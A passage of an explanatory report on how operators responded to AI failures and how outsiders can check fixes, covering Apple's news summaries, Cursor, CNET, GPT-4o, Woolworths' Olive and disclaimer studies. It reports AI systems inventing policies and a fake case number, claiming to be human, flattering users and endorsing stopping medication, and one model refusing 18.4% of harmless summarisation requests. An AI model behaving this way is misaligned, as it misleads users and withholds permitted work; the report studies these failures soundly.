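Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones and other Apple devices, includes a tool that summarizes notifications. In December 2024, some BBC readers received a summary with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Journalists and other users also reported false summaries of alerts from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

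Apple's AI news summaries were misleadingly labelled as well as inaccurate. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* explains that the notifications appeared to come from within the news organisations' own apps, with the false headlines next to their logos. A reader could reasonably think the BBC had written them.

Apple's first response dealt only with the label. The BBC complained in December and heard nothing until January 2025, when Apple promised a software update that would make the AI's role in the summaries clearer. Readers would have known that the BBC was not to blame for a false headline, but they would still have received it. Critics said the update did not go far enough, and Apple's AI soon produced another false summary, this time of a Washington Post alert.

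Later that month Apple changed course. Test versions of its next software update switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps, where the complaints had arisen. For other apps, Apple kept the summaries on and relabelled them by putting them in italics. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that firms had no systematic way to guarantee that apart from human oversight.

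The news summaries came back in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26, the next major version of the iPhone's software. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple said it had improved them and addressed issues that could cause confusion with headlines. Users could choose which categories of app to summarise, and the news summaries appeared in italics with a line attributing them to Apple Intelligence. News was also the only category with a warning in red, which AppleInsider quoted: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information". According to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*, the setup screen also included a warning that the feature would occasionally make mistakes that could misrepresent the original.

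The feature came back with clearer labels, a new choice for users and a claim of better performance. Outsiders could see the labels and the new choice, but they could not check the performance claim. heise's *AI summaries reactivated* gives an example from the test version, in which five items from Apple's own news app became "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". Each part was true, but the whole made little sense. This is a much milder failure than a false report of a suicide attempt, but a few such examples don't show how often serious errors still happen. heise suspected that the problem would be hard to remove, because the model has to shorten a text that is already short and cannot open the app or follow a link to find out more.

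The BBC asked Apple not to bring the summaries back. Apple restored them anyway, and 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* lists them among the features of iOS 26.

Two later studies tested the small language model that runs on Apple's devices, using the interface Apple gives outside developers. In AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the model's summaries of 200 invented news stories mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was White, 64% when Black and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model invented an association 15% of the time, usually one that followed a stereotype. Advice to verify the information is little help with the uneven mentions of ethnicity, because each summary may be accurate and the bias appears only across many of them.

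Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, gave Apple's model 310 emails, news items and technical texts to summarise. A second language model, whose judgements no human checked, rated 86.2% of the summaries faithful to the original, compared with 68.1% to 81.3% for three other small models. But Apple's model refused to summarise 18.4% of these harmless texts, while the others refused none.

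These results are only indirect evidence about news alerts. Pandey and colleagues point out that developers get a general version of the model, whereas Apple has a private version with extra training for tasks such as summarising. There is no comparable figure from December 2024. Apple's claim of improvement may be true, but no outside test appears to have put the same headlines through the old and new versions of the feature.

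They also tried to predict whether a confident answer to a short factual question was right, using 15 things a user could see, such as the answer's length and how much it hedged. Their best classifier scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They did not repeat this with summaries. If false summaries are as hard to spot, a reader who follows Apple's advice to verify them has to open every alert, and the summary saves no time.

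### Cursor's support bot

Cursor is an AI tool for writing software. In April 2025 a developer who asked its support service for help got a reply from "Sam" saying that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. The story spread on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News before the company corrected it, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*.

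Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied on Reddit that customers were free to use the product on several machines and blamed "a front-line AI support bot". On Hacker News, he said the company had refunded the customer and now clearly labelled AI replies to support emails. Cursor also looked into a change to its login system that could have been logging people out, the sort of problem customers had written in about.

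The label fixed a real fault, because a first name and an ordinary email reply suggest a human employee who knows the company's rules, much as the Roman collar suggested Father Justin was a priest. A customer who knows the reply is automatic has a reason to check it before cancelling a subscription. But the label doesn't make the bot less likely to invent another policy. Truell's public comments described no change to how the bot found or checked its answers, and there appears to be no public retest. Cursor may have made such a change without announcing it.

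Truell's correction was also a fairly effective remedy for this particular falsehood, because anyone who later searched for the device limit could find a co-founder denying it. However, the next invented policy would need a separate correction.

### CNET's AI-written articles

Starting in November 2022, CNET published 77 articles produced with an AI tool, mostly short explanations of personal finance. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers learned of the AI's role only if they hovered over it. In January 2023 the news site Futurism drew attention to the articles and then to their mistakes. One article gave the first-year earnings on a $10,000 deposit at 3% interest as $10,300 instead of $300.

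CNET corrected that article and added a notice to others saying that editors were reviewing them for accuracy. It also changed the byline to "CNET Money" and moved the AI disclosure to where readers could see it without searching. Moving the disclosure addressed the complaint that CNET had hidden the AI's role. Readers could tell from the review notice that a page might be wrong, but not which sentences to doubt.

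CNET then did more than change labels. It paused its use of the tool, checked all 77 articles, and issued corrections to 41 of them, or 53%. Some of the errors were minor, such as incomplete company names. In June 2023 it adopted a policy against publishing stories written entirely by AI, and staff writers substantially revised the old ones. The review notice was therefore a sensible stopgap, because checking dozens of articles takes longer than posting a warning.

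Published articles are also much easier to check than a chatbot. The text stays the same until somebody edits it, so a reader can return to the page and see whether the wrong sum is still there. Correcting the articles did not correct the tool, so CNET paused it and then changed the job it would give AI.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that its answers had become sycophantic, meaning too flattering and too agreeable. Some posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business ideas or supported a decision to stop taking medication.

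OpenAI first edited the system prompt, late on 27 April, to reduce the flattery quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Both steps changed the system's behaviour. The prompt edit was a stopgap like CNET's notice, but the notice only warned readers.

In a longer explanation on 2 May, OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of changes in training. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this reward had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model. It promised to treat problems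 of this kind as reasons to block a future release.

This history is a reason for caution about the ratings in the MyCity dispute. A low share of complaints doesn't establish that the answers were good, because users may not complain about a bad answer if it pleases them.

The model was called GPT-4o before the update, during the roughly four days of heavy flattery and after the rollback, so users could not tell from the name that its behaviour had changed twice. The rollback removed what the update had added, but not any tendency to flatter that the earlier version already had, and researchers had been finding sycophancy in language models for years. OpenAI's public explanations did not include rates of sycophancy before and after the rollback, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

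The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths made a smaller reversal of the same sort in 2026. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the chain's assistant, Olive, had begun to mention its "mother" to customers without prompting. This happened because Woolworths had tried to make Olive more personable, and the company quickly undid the change. Customers kept complaining about the quality of Olive's answers, which the reversal was unlikely to improve.

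### The Who Gives A Crap support agent

Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, told its customers in 2026 that prices would rise by a few dollars. The old price was $66 for 48 rolls. A typo in one customer's email put the new price at $69.50 for 24 rolls instead of 48. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* calculates that this would have raised the cost of a roll from $1.38 to $2.90. The correct new cost was about $1.45.

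When the customer wrote back to check, an AI agent replying as the company's "Customer Happiness Team" confirmed the wrong price and apologised for "unclear messaging". After the news site SmartCompany took up the story, the company said it had shut the agent down immediately and sent the customer a correction. There is no report of a new name or disclaimer. Shutting the agent down also stopped it from sending messages under a human team's name, so the company no longer needed to label them.

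The company added, "We have identified the root cause of the issue and have corrected it." The root cause is unclear. It could have been the error in the email, wrong information given to the agent, or the agent's tendency to agree with whatever a customer had in front of them. Correcting the email would prevent a repeat of this exact conversation but not a similar one about another product. Nobody outside the company can test the agent while it is off. According to Mitchell, the company was still evaluating what part AI should play in customer support, so the withdrawal may be temporary, as Apple's was for news.

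A company with human support staff can switch off an agent like this fairly easily, because customers can still get an answer. But having a fallback evidently isn't enough to make an operator use it. New York City left its chatbot running for almost two years, even though people could have used the ordinary web pages it drew on.

Other incidents are too poorly documented to compare. In April 2026, an AI support agent at Meta told the video maker Daniel Fisk Bennett that it was passing his request to a human and gave him a case number. When Bennett challenged it, it replied that it had made up the number "to play along". Neither Mitchell nor CXM mentions Meta changing the agent or its label.

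### Substitute, stopgap or part of a fix

MyCity is the clearest case of relabelling a system instead of fixing it, at least at first. In the first week of April 2024, the city had changed the notice, but the chatbot was still giving unlawful advice and no restriction had been confirmed. The case is less clear-cut after that, because by 2025 the city had improved some answers and apparently restricted the topics, though it kept the beta label.

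Apple planned to label its summaries instead of fixing them, but dropped this plan within weeks. When the summaries returned, they came with both a label and a claimed improvement. Cursor's label properly corrected the bot's false identity, but the public evidence suggests Cursor used it instead of making the bot's answers more reliable. CNET used a review notice as a stopgap and kept its clearer disclosure of AI as part of the fix.

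A warning posted until a system is fixed can at first look the same as one posted instead of a fix. CNET and New York City both posted a warning within days and promised to fix the errors. CNET's warning became a stopgap because editors then checked every article, which was possible with 77 finished texts. The city's chatbot could be asked an unlimited number of questions, and the city's promise included no date or measure of success.

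| Case | Change to the label | Change to behaviour or availability | Later evidence | Role of the relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity | Stronger beta notice and a warning not to use answers as advice | Some better answers, apparent limits on topics, withdrawal in 2026 | False answers within days, then inconsistent answers and needless refusals in 2025 | Substitute at first, then alongside a partial fix |
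| Apple news summaries | Italics, a line naming the AI, a red warning | Off for news in January 2025, back in iOS 26 with a claimed improvement | Some confusing summaries, no comparison on the same headlines | Planned as a substitute, then part of a claimed fix |
| Cursor | AI label on support emails | Public correction, no announced change to the bot's answers | No known retest | Fix for the false identity, apparent substitute for better answers |
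| CNET | Review notice, new byline, visible disclosure | Tool paused, 41 of 77 articles corrected, later revisions by staff | Corrections visible in the articles | Stopgap, then part of the fix |
| GPT-4o | None | Prompt edit, then return to the earlier version | No published rates before and after | None |
| Who Gives A Crap | None reported | Agent withdrawn | No retest possible while it is off | None |

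## How can an outsider tell whether the behaviour was fixed?

In February 2026, Woolworths announced that it had removed the lines in which its assistant, Olive, talked about its mother. It may well have done so, but someone outside the company could confirm this only by retesting Olive.

### What Woolworths announced

CX Today's *Woolworths "Angry Mother" AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026) quotes a customer who had called to reschedule a delivery. Olive asked for a date of birth and then "started rambling about how its mother was born in the same year". RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) describes another call in which Olive claimed to be a real person and talked about its mother's angry voice.

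Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026) gives the fullest version of the company's statement. Woolworths said that a team member had written some responses about birthdays several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that "we recently removed this particular scripting" after customer feedback. So Woolworths says it deleted an old script, whereas Mitchell's account had suggested that it reversed a recent change.

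Woolworths' statement gives a cause, which many operators don't do. It gives no date beyond "recently", no version number and no test result, so an outsider can't sort customers' reports into calls from before and after Woolworths removed the script. The cause is also open to some doubt. The AI Incident Database's title for the case places it after an upgrade to Google's Gemini model, and if a language model had made up the stories, deleting a script would not stop them. Woolworths' explanation fits the birthday stories better than it fits Olive's claim to be a real person, because the stories follow a pattern: the customer gives a birth date, and Olive claims to have a relative born that year.

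Olive also had a pricing fault, which the statement did not cover and which removing the birthday script could not correct. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, writes in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that testing had revealed wrong prices for basic items. When Gal asked what a particular product cost, Olive checked whether it was in stock and explained the pickup fees.

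Outsiders can no longer run a clean retest of Olive. On 29 June 2026, *Woolworths takes the hassle out of the weekly shop* (Woolworths Group, 2026) announced a major upgrade that added meal planning and help with budgets. Anyone who calls Olive today is testing a different product, so a good answer would not show that the removal in February worked.

### Changing answers and changing services

How much a chatbot's answers vary depends on the subject. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot set-ups rate 40 actions by US presidents twice a day for 30 days, on a scale from −5 (harmful) to +5 (beneficial). When the same prompt was entered twice in a row, the two ratings of an action had opposite signs in under 1% of cases for Anthropic's Claude models and almost 4% for Google's Gemini. An earlier audit of three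 chatbots, which Vasilyev cites, found far more variation. For up to 53% of its prompts, which were based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the accuracy of the answer differed from one new chat to the next. A tester therefore has to measure the variation for the fault in question.

The service can also change during the test. Vasilyev found three such changes in one month:

- Mistral, a French AI company, moved the test account to a new version of its app. The main visible sign was a new name for the private-chat option, but the comments explaining each rating became three to four times longer, and the model's stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale.
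- Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data on six days, and its answers changed on the same days.
- Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral ratings on five days in the week before its successor came out, then returned to normal. Nothing in the app showed this.

A tester who checked a patch to Opus 5 on one of those five days could have credited the patch with a change that was gone a week later.

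Developers who reach a model through an API, the interface that lets one program use another, face the same problem. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 such services every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely first pieces of a reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests a change in the model or in the system that runs it. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

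This check costs about 14 cents a year per service, so almost anyone could run it. It can show when a retest is due, but not what changed or whether the change was related to a particular fault. It works only where the provider releases the probabilities, which 23% of the services reachable through one large gateway did.

### A retest, step by step

1. **Save the original inputs.** Keep the exact wording, including typing errors, and everything the user entered earlier in the conversation. Record the date, the product and the kind of account. Screenshots on social media often leave out the earlier messages.
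2. **Write paraphrases and related questions.** A filter may miss a reworded request. There appears to be no well-documented case of a patch that failed in just this way, but New York's auditors found that word order alone could change MyCity's answers. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on a saved set of inputs and on a fresh one. The fresh set should include some harmless questions on the same topic, because an operator can also remove a fault by making the system refuse too much.
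3. **Fix the product, the version and the account type.** The app and the API can behave very differently even when they carry the same model name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour in GPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI provides that API version for studying the app's behaviour. Account type matters because companies often release changes in stages. Mistral moved its free and paid accounts to the new app in phases, so two people asking the same question on the same day could have reached different systems.
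4. **Repeat each input in a new conversation, over several days.** Starting afresh keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. Spreading the trials out makes it less likely that they all fall in an odd week like that of Opus 5.
5. **Define a failure before reading the answers.** For the Gatorade question, it might be any reply that approves the baptism, even with a warning attached.
6. **Score blind.** Someone removes dates and version names from the answers and shuffles old and new together, so that the scorers don't know which version produced which. Two people should score each answer separately. In the ChatGPT study, the research assistants scored replies while pasting messages into the app, so they could see which model they were using. Their scores for individual behaviours agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, but the main results held whichever person's scores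 Kirgis and colleagues used.

Olive's faults would have needed different tests. If a script produced the birthday stories, the same birth date should have triggered the same story nearly every time, so one or two calls per date would have been enough. But the tester would have needed to try many dates, because customers heard about an uncle as well as a mother. To test prices, the tester would have had to ask repeatedly about many products and check each answer against that day's actual price. The tester would also have had to ask Olive whether it was a person. All these tests would have had to be done by phone, because that was where customers had encountered the faults.

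### How many trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability *p* each time it receives a certain input, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a failure rate of 10% and 30 trials, that is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. A tester who sees no failures in 30 trials can therefore rule out rates above roughly 10% at the 95% confidence level, but can't rule out 5%. When no trial fails, the highest rate the tester can't rule out is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

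| Trials without a failure | Highest true failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a 1% rate of dangerous answers may be too high. At that rate, a health chatbot that answers 10,000 questions about doses in a year could give 100 dangerous answers.

These limits describe the current system and don't show that it has improved. If the fault appeared in one answer out of 50, an unchanged system would still pass all 30 trials about 55% of the time. To show that the failure rate fell, the tester needs to know the rate before the fix. Social media posts can't supply it, because people share the strange answers and not the ordinary ones.

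The next table gives the number of trials needed before the fix, and again after it, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20%. At the conventional threshold it uses, an unchanged system would appear to have changed 5% of the time.

| Failure rate after the fix | Trials before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 900 |
| 10% | about 200 |
| 5% | about 75 |

With only 30 trials before the change and 30 after, a tester would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%. The expected result, 6 failures before and 3 after, could easily be luck.

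All these figures assume that the trials are independent, but repeats of one wording may not be. Suppose a tester gets 300 clean trials by sending 10 wordings 30 times each. If every wording either always fails or never fails, the tester has really examined only 10 cases, and up to 26% of possible wordings could still trigger the fault. Sending 30 wordings 10 times each would be better and take the same amount of work.

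Outsiders rarely have a proper sample of the system's original behaviour, since the operator may change the system within hours of the first complaint. A journalist who finds a fault can collect one by running 200 trials before calling the press office.

### Audits that went back

The best-known repeat audit began with the Gender Shades study, which in May 2017 tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The three products tested, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, all made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers told the companies privately in December 2017 and published the results, naming the companies, in February 2018.

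Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same set of photographs, which nobody had yet given to the companies. All three had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named:

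| | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, August 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | 8.7% | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | 6.6% | 22.5% |

The fall in errors at the named companies is strong evidence that their software changed. It's weaker evidence that public criticism caused the change, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too.

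Outsiders could also use the retest to check a company's own figures. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, but it had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will see an error rate closer to 17%.

A follow-up, *Saving Face* (2020), found that for both Amazon and Microsoft, the gaps between groups were smallest in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. The companies may have improved mainly what they expected outsiders to measure. This is the closest parallel to a chatbot patch that covers only the published example, and a good reason to keep some test questions private.

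Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, after a public backlash over chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user with manic, delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn. Replacing a whole model changes many things at once, so the comparison can't show which of OpenAI's decisions helped.

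They also compared their October 2025 results for the API version of GPT-5 with an earlier benchmark's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour had outweighed helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help, by about ten to one. By October the ratio had reversed, though the model name was the same. Differences in how the two teams ran the test could explain part of the swing, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two dates, so GPT-5 itself probably changed.

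### What operators could publish

An operator can make a fix much easier to check by publishing what changed and when. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

| What the company could publish | What an outsider could then check | Who does so |
|---|---|---|
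| Version names for the API | Whether two tests used the same version | All nine |
| The dated version behind the chatbot app | The same, for ordinary users | None of the seven with a comparable app |
| Notes on behaviour changes in each version | What the company says it changed | Three or four of nine (the paper gives both numbers) |
| Safety results compared across versions | How far a failure rate fell | Six of nine |
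| A way to match the running system to the tested one | Whether the results apply to the product in use | None of nine |

A version name is useful only if it always refers to the same model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, instead identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a tester who saved the code can later confirm that the same version is still running.

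Anthropic also publishes dated system prompts for Claude. Vasilyev used them to investigate Opus 5's odd week and found only one version, dated 24 July. So no documented change to the instructions could explain the neutral ratings, and their cause is still unknown.

Before-and-after results need to cover the content of answers. *RADE* proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a transfer to a human. By this measure, a chatbot that switched from approving Gatorade for baptism to forbidding it would show no change, because both replies are answers. *RADE* therefore pairs the measure with a score for correctness. An operator should also compare repeated runs of the old version, since random variation alone can produce a difference.

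These practices concern the companies that develop models, but a supermarket or a city often builds its assistant on another company's model. Such an operator could publish its instructions to the model and its test results, but its supplier might later undo the fix. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that suppliers can change a model without changing its version or the address through which customers reach it. It proposes automatic tests that block an update until the update meets the operator's standards. This is possible only if the supplier lets the operator delay the update.

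Outside testers may also need permission. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined either ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. Cohere, one of the highest scorers for disclosure, forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". A tester who runs 200 trials before a fix and 200 after may therefore be breaking the terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

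## Do disclaimers change how much people trust and rely on AI answers?

If an operator adds a disclaimer instead of fixing a system, a retest can show that the system still gives the same wrong answer. The disclaimer then protects users only if it changes what they do with that answer.

For a warning to work, users have to notice it, understand it, believe that it applies to the answer in front of them, and act on it. A shop owner who asked New York City's MyCity chatbot whether she could refuse cash, for example, would have had to see the notice on the page, understand that it warned of incorrect answers, believe that the answer to such a simple question could be one of them, and look up the rule. If 70% of the users who reach each step complete it, only 24% (0.7<sup>4</sup>) complete all four.

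People who try to verify an AI answer can still fail, so *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on chatbots that speak for a company or public body, separates trying to verify an answer from succeeding. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a medical experiment by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), one participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers. Half of those answers were wrong, the same rate expected from guessing on questions with two possible answers.

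Most studies can't show where in this chain a warning failed. Of the 18 studies the review lists, nearly all measure whether people relied on the AI, but only two examine whether people became sceptical. According to the review, an organisation's marketing can also work against its own disclaimer. New York City, for instance, warned about MyCity's errors after promising "trusted information".

### Why standing notices wear off

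People tend to stop noticing things that never change, which psychologists call habituation. A related problem is alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. If a chatbot is right 95 times out of 100, a user who follows its disclaimer and checks every answer will find nothing wrong 95 times, so it's understandable if they stop checking.

A notice under every answer also gives no clue about which answers are wrong. By Bayes' rule, seeing the notice multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by this ratio:

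P(notice | wrong answer) / P(notice | right answer)

If the notice appears with every answer, right or wrong, seeing it doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is wrong. A newcomer may still learn from it that the system makes mistakes, or it may prompt someone to think harder. But suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time, and the notice appears with 60% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones. An answer with the notice would then have a 24% chance of being wrong, and the user would have a good reason to check it.

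Some models add disclaimers to only some of their replies, but this helps only if the disclaimers tend to appear in the replies that contain errors. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* looked for this pattern in answers about ten invented eye emergencies. DeepSeek R1's answers showed almost no linear correlation between how often they had a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

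Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, suggest varying the wording of disclaimers or showing them only where errors are common. They expect a fixed disclaimer to work best on new or occasional users, but did not test this. Their participants answered only four questions each, too few to get used to a notice. In the longest of the other disclaimer experiments, participants saw only 15 short conversations. Habituation is a plausible problem for AI disclaimers, but these experiments can't show how quickly it sets in.

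A disclaimer can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, mentions a respondent who grew more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

### Suspicion is not discrimination

Experiments on disclaimers measure up to three outcomes: stated trust, reliance on wrong answers, and discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A simple measure of discrimination is the share of right answers a user accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept.

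In the earlier example of a stern disclaimer, the user could not tell right answers from wrong ones, and general suspicion led to fewer appropriate decisions. This can also happen when the user has some ability to tell them apart, and the size of the effect depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose a user accepts 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and a disclaimer lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. The table compares this general suspicion with a warning that makes the user reject more wrong answers but no more right ones.

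| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Appropriate decisions per 100, chatbot 80% right | Appropriate decisions per 100, chatbot 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 82 | 70 |
| General suspicion | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70 | 70 |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 86 | 80 |

General suspicion leads the user to accept 4 fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that is right 80% of the time, but also 16 fewer right ones. The user accepts 10 fewer of each from the chatbot that is right half the time, so the gain and loss cancel out. Experimenters often make about half of the AI's advice wrong to collect enough data on errors, so a disclaimer that looks harmless in these experiments could do damage when attached to a system that is usually right.

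### One disclaimer, two tasks

Bo and colleagues' experiment is the most informative test of a disclaimer because it measured reliance on good and bad advice separately. They recruited 400 people in the United States online. Each person answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. They received a small bonus for being right.

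One group saw only the advice. A second saw the advice followed by "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and a statement that the AI might not know the full context. A third saw the advice with the AI's less certain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the AI's reasoning without its final answer.

The next table shows how often people in the first two groups followed advice that differed from their own first answer. In the jar task, advice counted as good if it was closer to the true number than the person's own guess, and people counted as following it if they moved more than halfway towards it.

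| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Jars, no disclaimer | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 21 points |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed less bad advice and, if anything, more good advice. Bo and colleagues measured how well people distinguished good advice from bad by dividing the percentage of good advice they followed by the percentage of bad advice they followed. With the disclaimer, this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 on the LSAT questions (*p* = 0.04), but only from 1.32 to 1.38 in the jar task (*p* = 0.4), where the disclaimer seems to have made people a little more suspicious of all advice.

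The ratio can rise without better discrimination. In the invented example, general suspicion raises it from 1.8 to 2.3 while the gap stays at 40 points. Similarly, in the jar task, the ratio rose from 1.45 to 1.91 but the gap grew only from 15 points to 18 under the strictest definition of reliance, which counted only people who adopted the AI's number almost exactly. The LSAT result is more convincing because both measures improved.

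The result still comes from only two questions. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons between the disclaimer and plain advice, counting the different definitions of reliance, and a single *p*-value of 0.04 among them is not strong evidence. The groups' final scores on the LSAT questions also did not differ significantly.

The more elaborate designs did no better. On the LSAT questions, highlighting uncertain words reduced the share of people who followed bad advice to 38%, but the share who followed good advice also fell, to 52%. When the final answer was left out, the shares were 37% and 58%, and people spent much longer on the advice. Neither design improved the ratio significantly. As for stated trust, people rated the advice as less helpful under all three designs, but as less accurate only when it had highlighting.

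### ChatGPT's own notice

ChatGPT has used a shorter disclaimer: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Two teams have tested it, and neither found a clear effect.

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing that the other was correct. Half the students also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

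The trial is less conclusive than its title. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have more than halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. The students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier research. Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students' opinion of ChatGPT was already too low for a warning to reduce it much. The team wrote the cases to be ambiguous, so neither diagnosis was clearly wrong. The trial therefore could not measure overreliance or how well students told good advice from bad.

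The other team, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), used a text that was actually misleading. In the first of two experiments in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, they used ChatGPT to produce a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They divided 603 American adults into six groups of about 100. One group read the article with ChatGPT's notice after it, another read it with no notice, and a control group read about a retiring radio host. Participants then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how much they agreed with claims such as that tax cuts for high earners would benefit all of society.

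The article influenced its readers, and the notice did not noticeably reduce that influence. The notice explained less than 0.1% of the variation in agreement (*p* = 0.64), and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by nearly 6 to 1. For trust, the same analysis favoured no effect by only 1.6 to 1, so a small fall in trust is possible.

A longer warning lowered people's trust in AI but not their reliance on it. People who read 174 words on how AI can repeat human biases and invent facts before reading the article trusted AI less, but the article influenced them just as much. A general warning gives readers a reason to doubt a text without identifying its flaws, and Spearing and colleagues think these readers may not have known enough economics to find the flaws themselves.

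The second experiment, with 620 people and a new article that included invented experts and statistics, added a correction. The 77-word correction told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations, a modest but statistically significant effect. The general warning's reduction of 0.25 was not significant, and neither was the difference between the two. Only people who received both were statistically indistinguishable from those who had never read the misleading arguments.

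After an AI incident, an operator can often write this kind of correction because it knows of at least one wrong answer. Cursor's co-founder did so when he publicly denied the device limit that the company's support bot had invented. New York City could have told MyCity's users that the chatbot had been wrong about tips, cash and housing vouchers, but it posted a stronger general notice instead.

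### Disclaimers on medical advice

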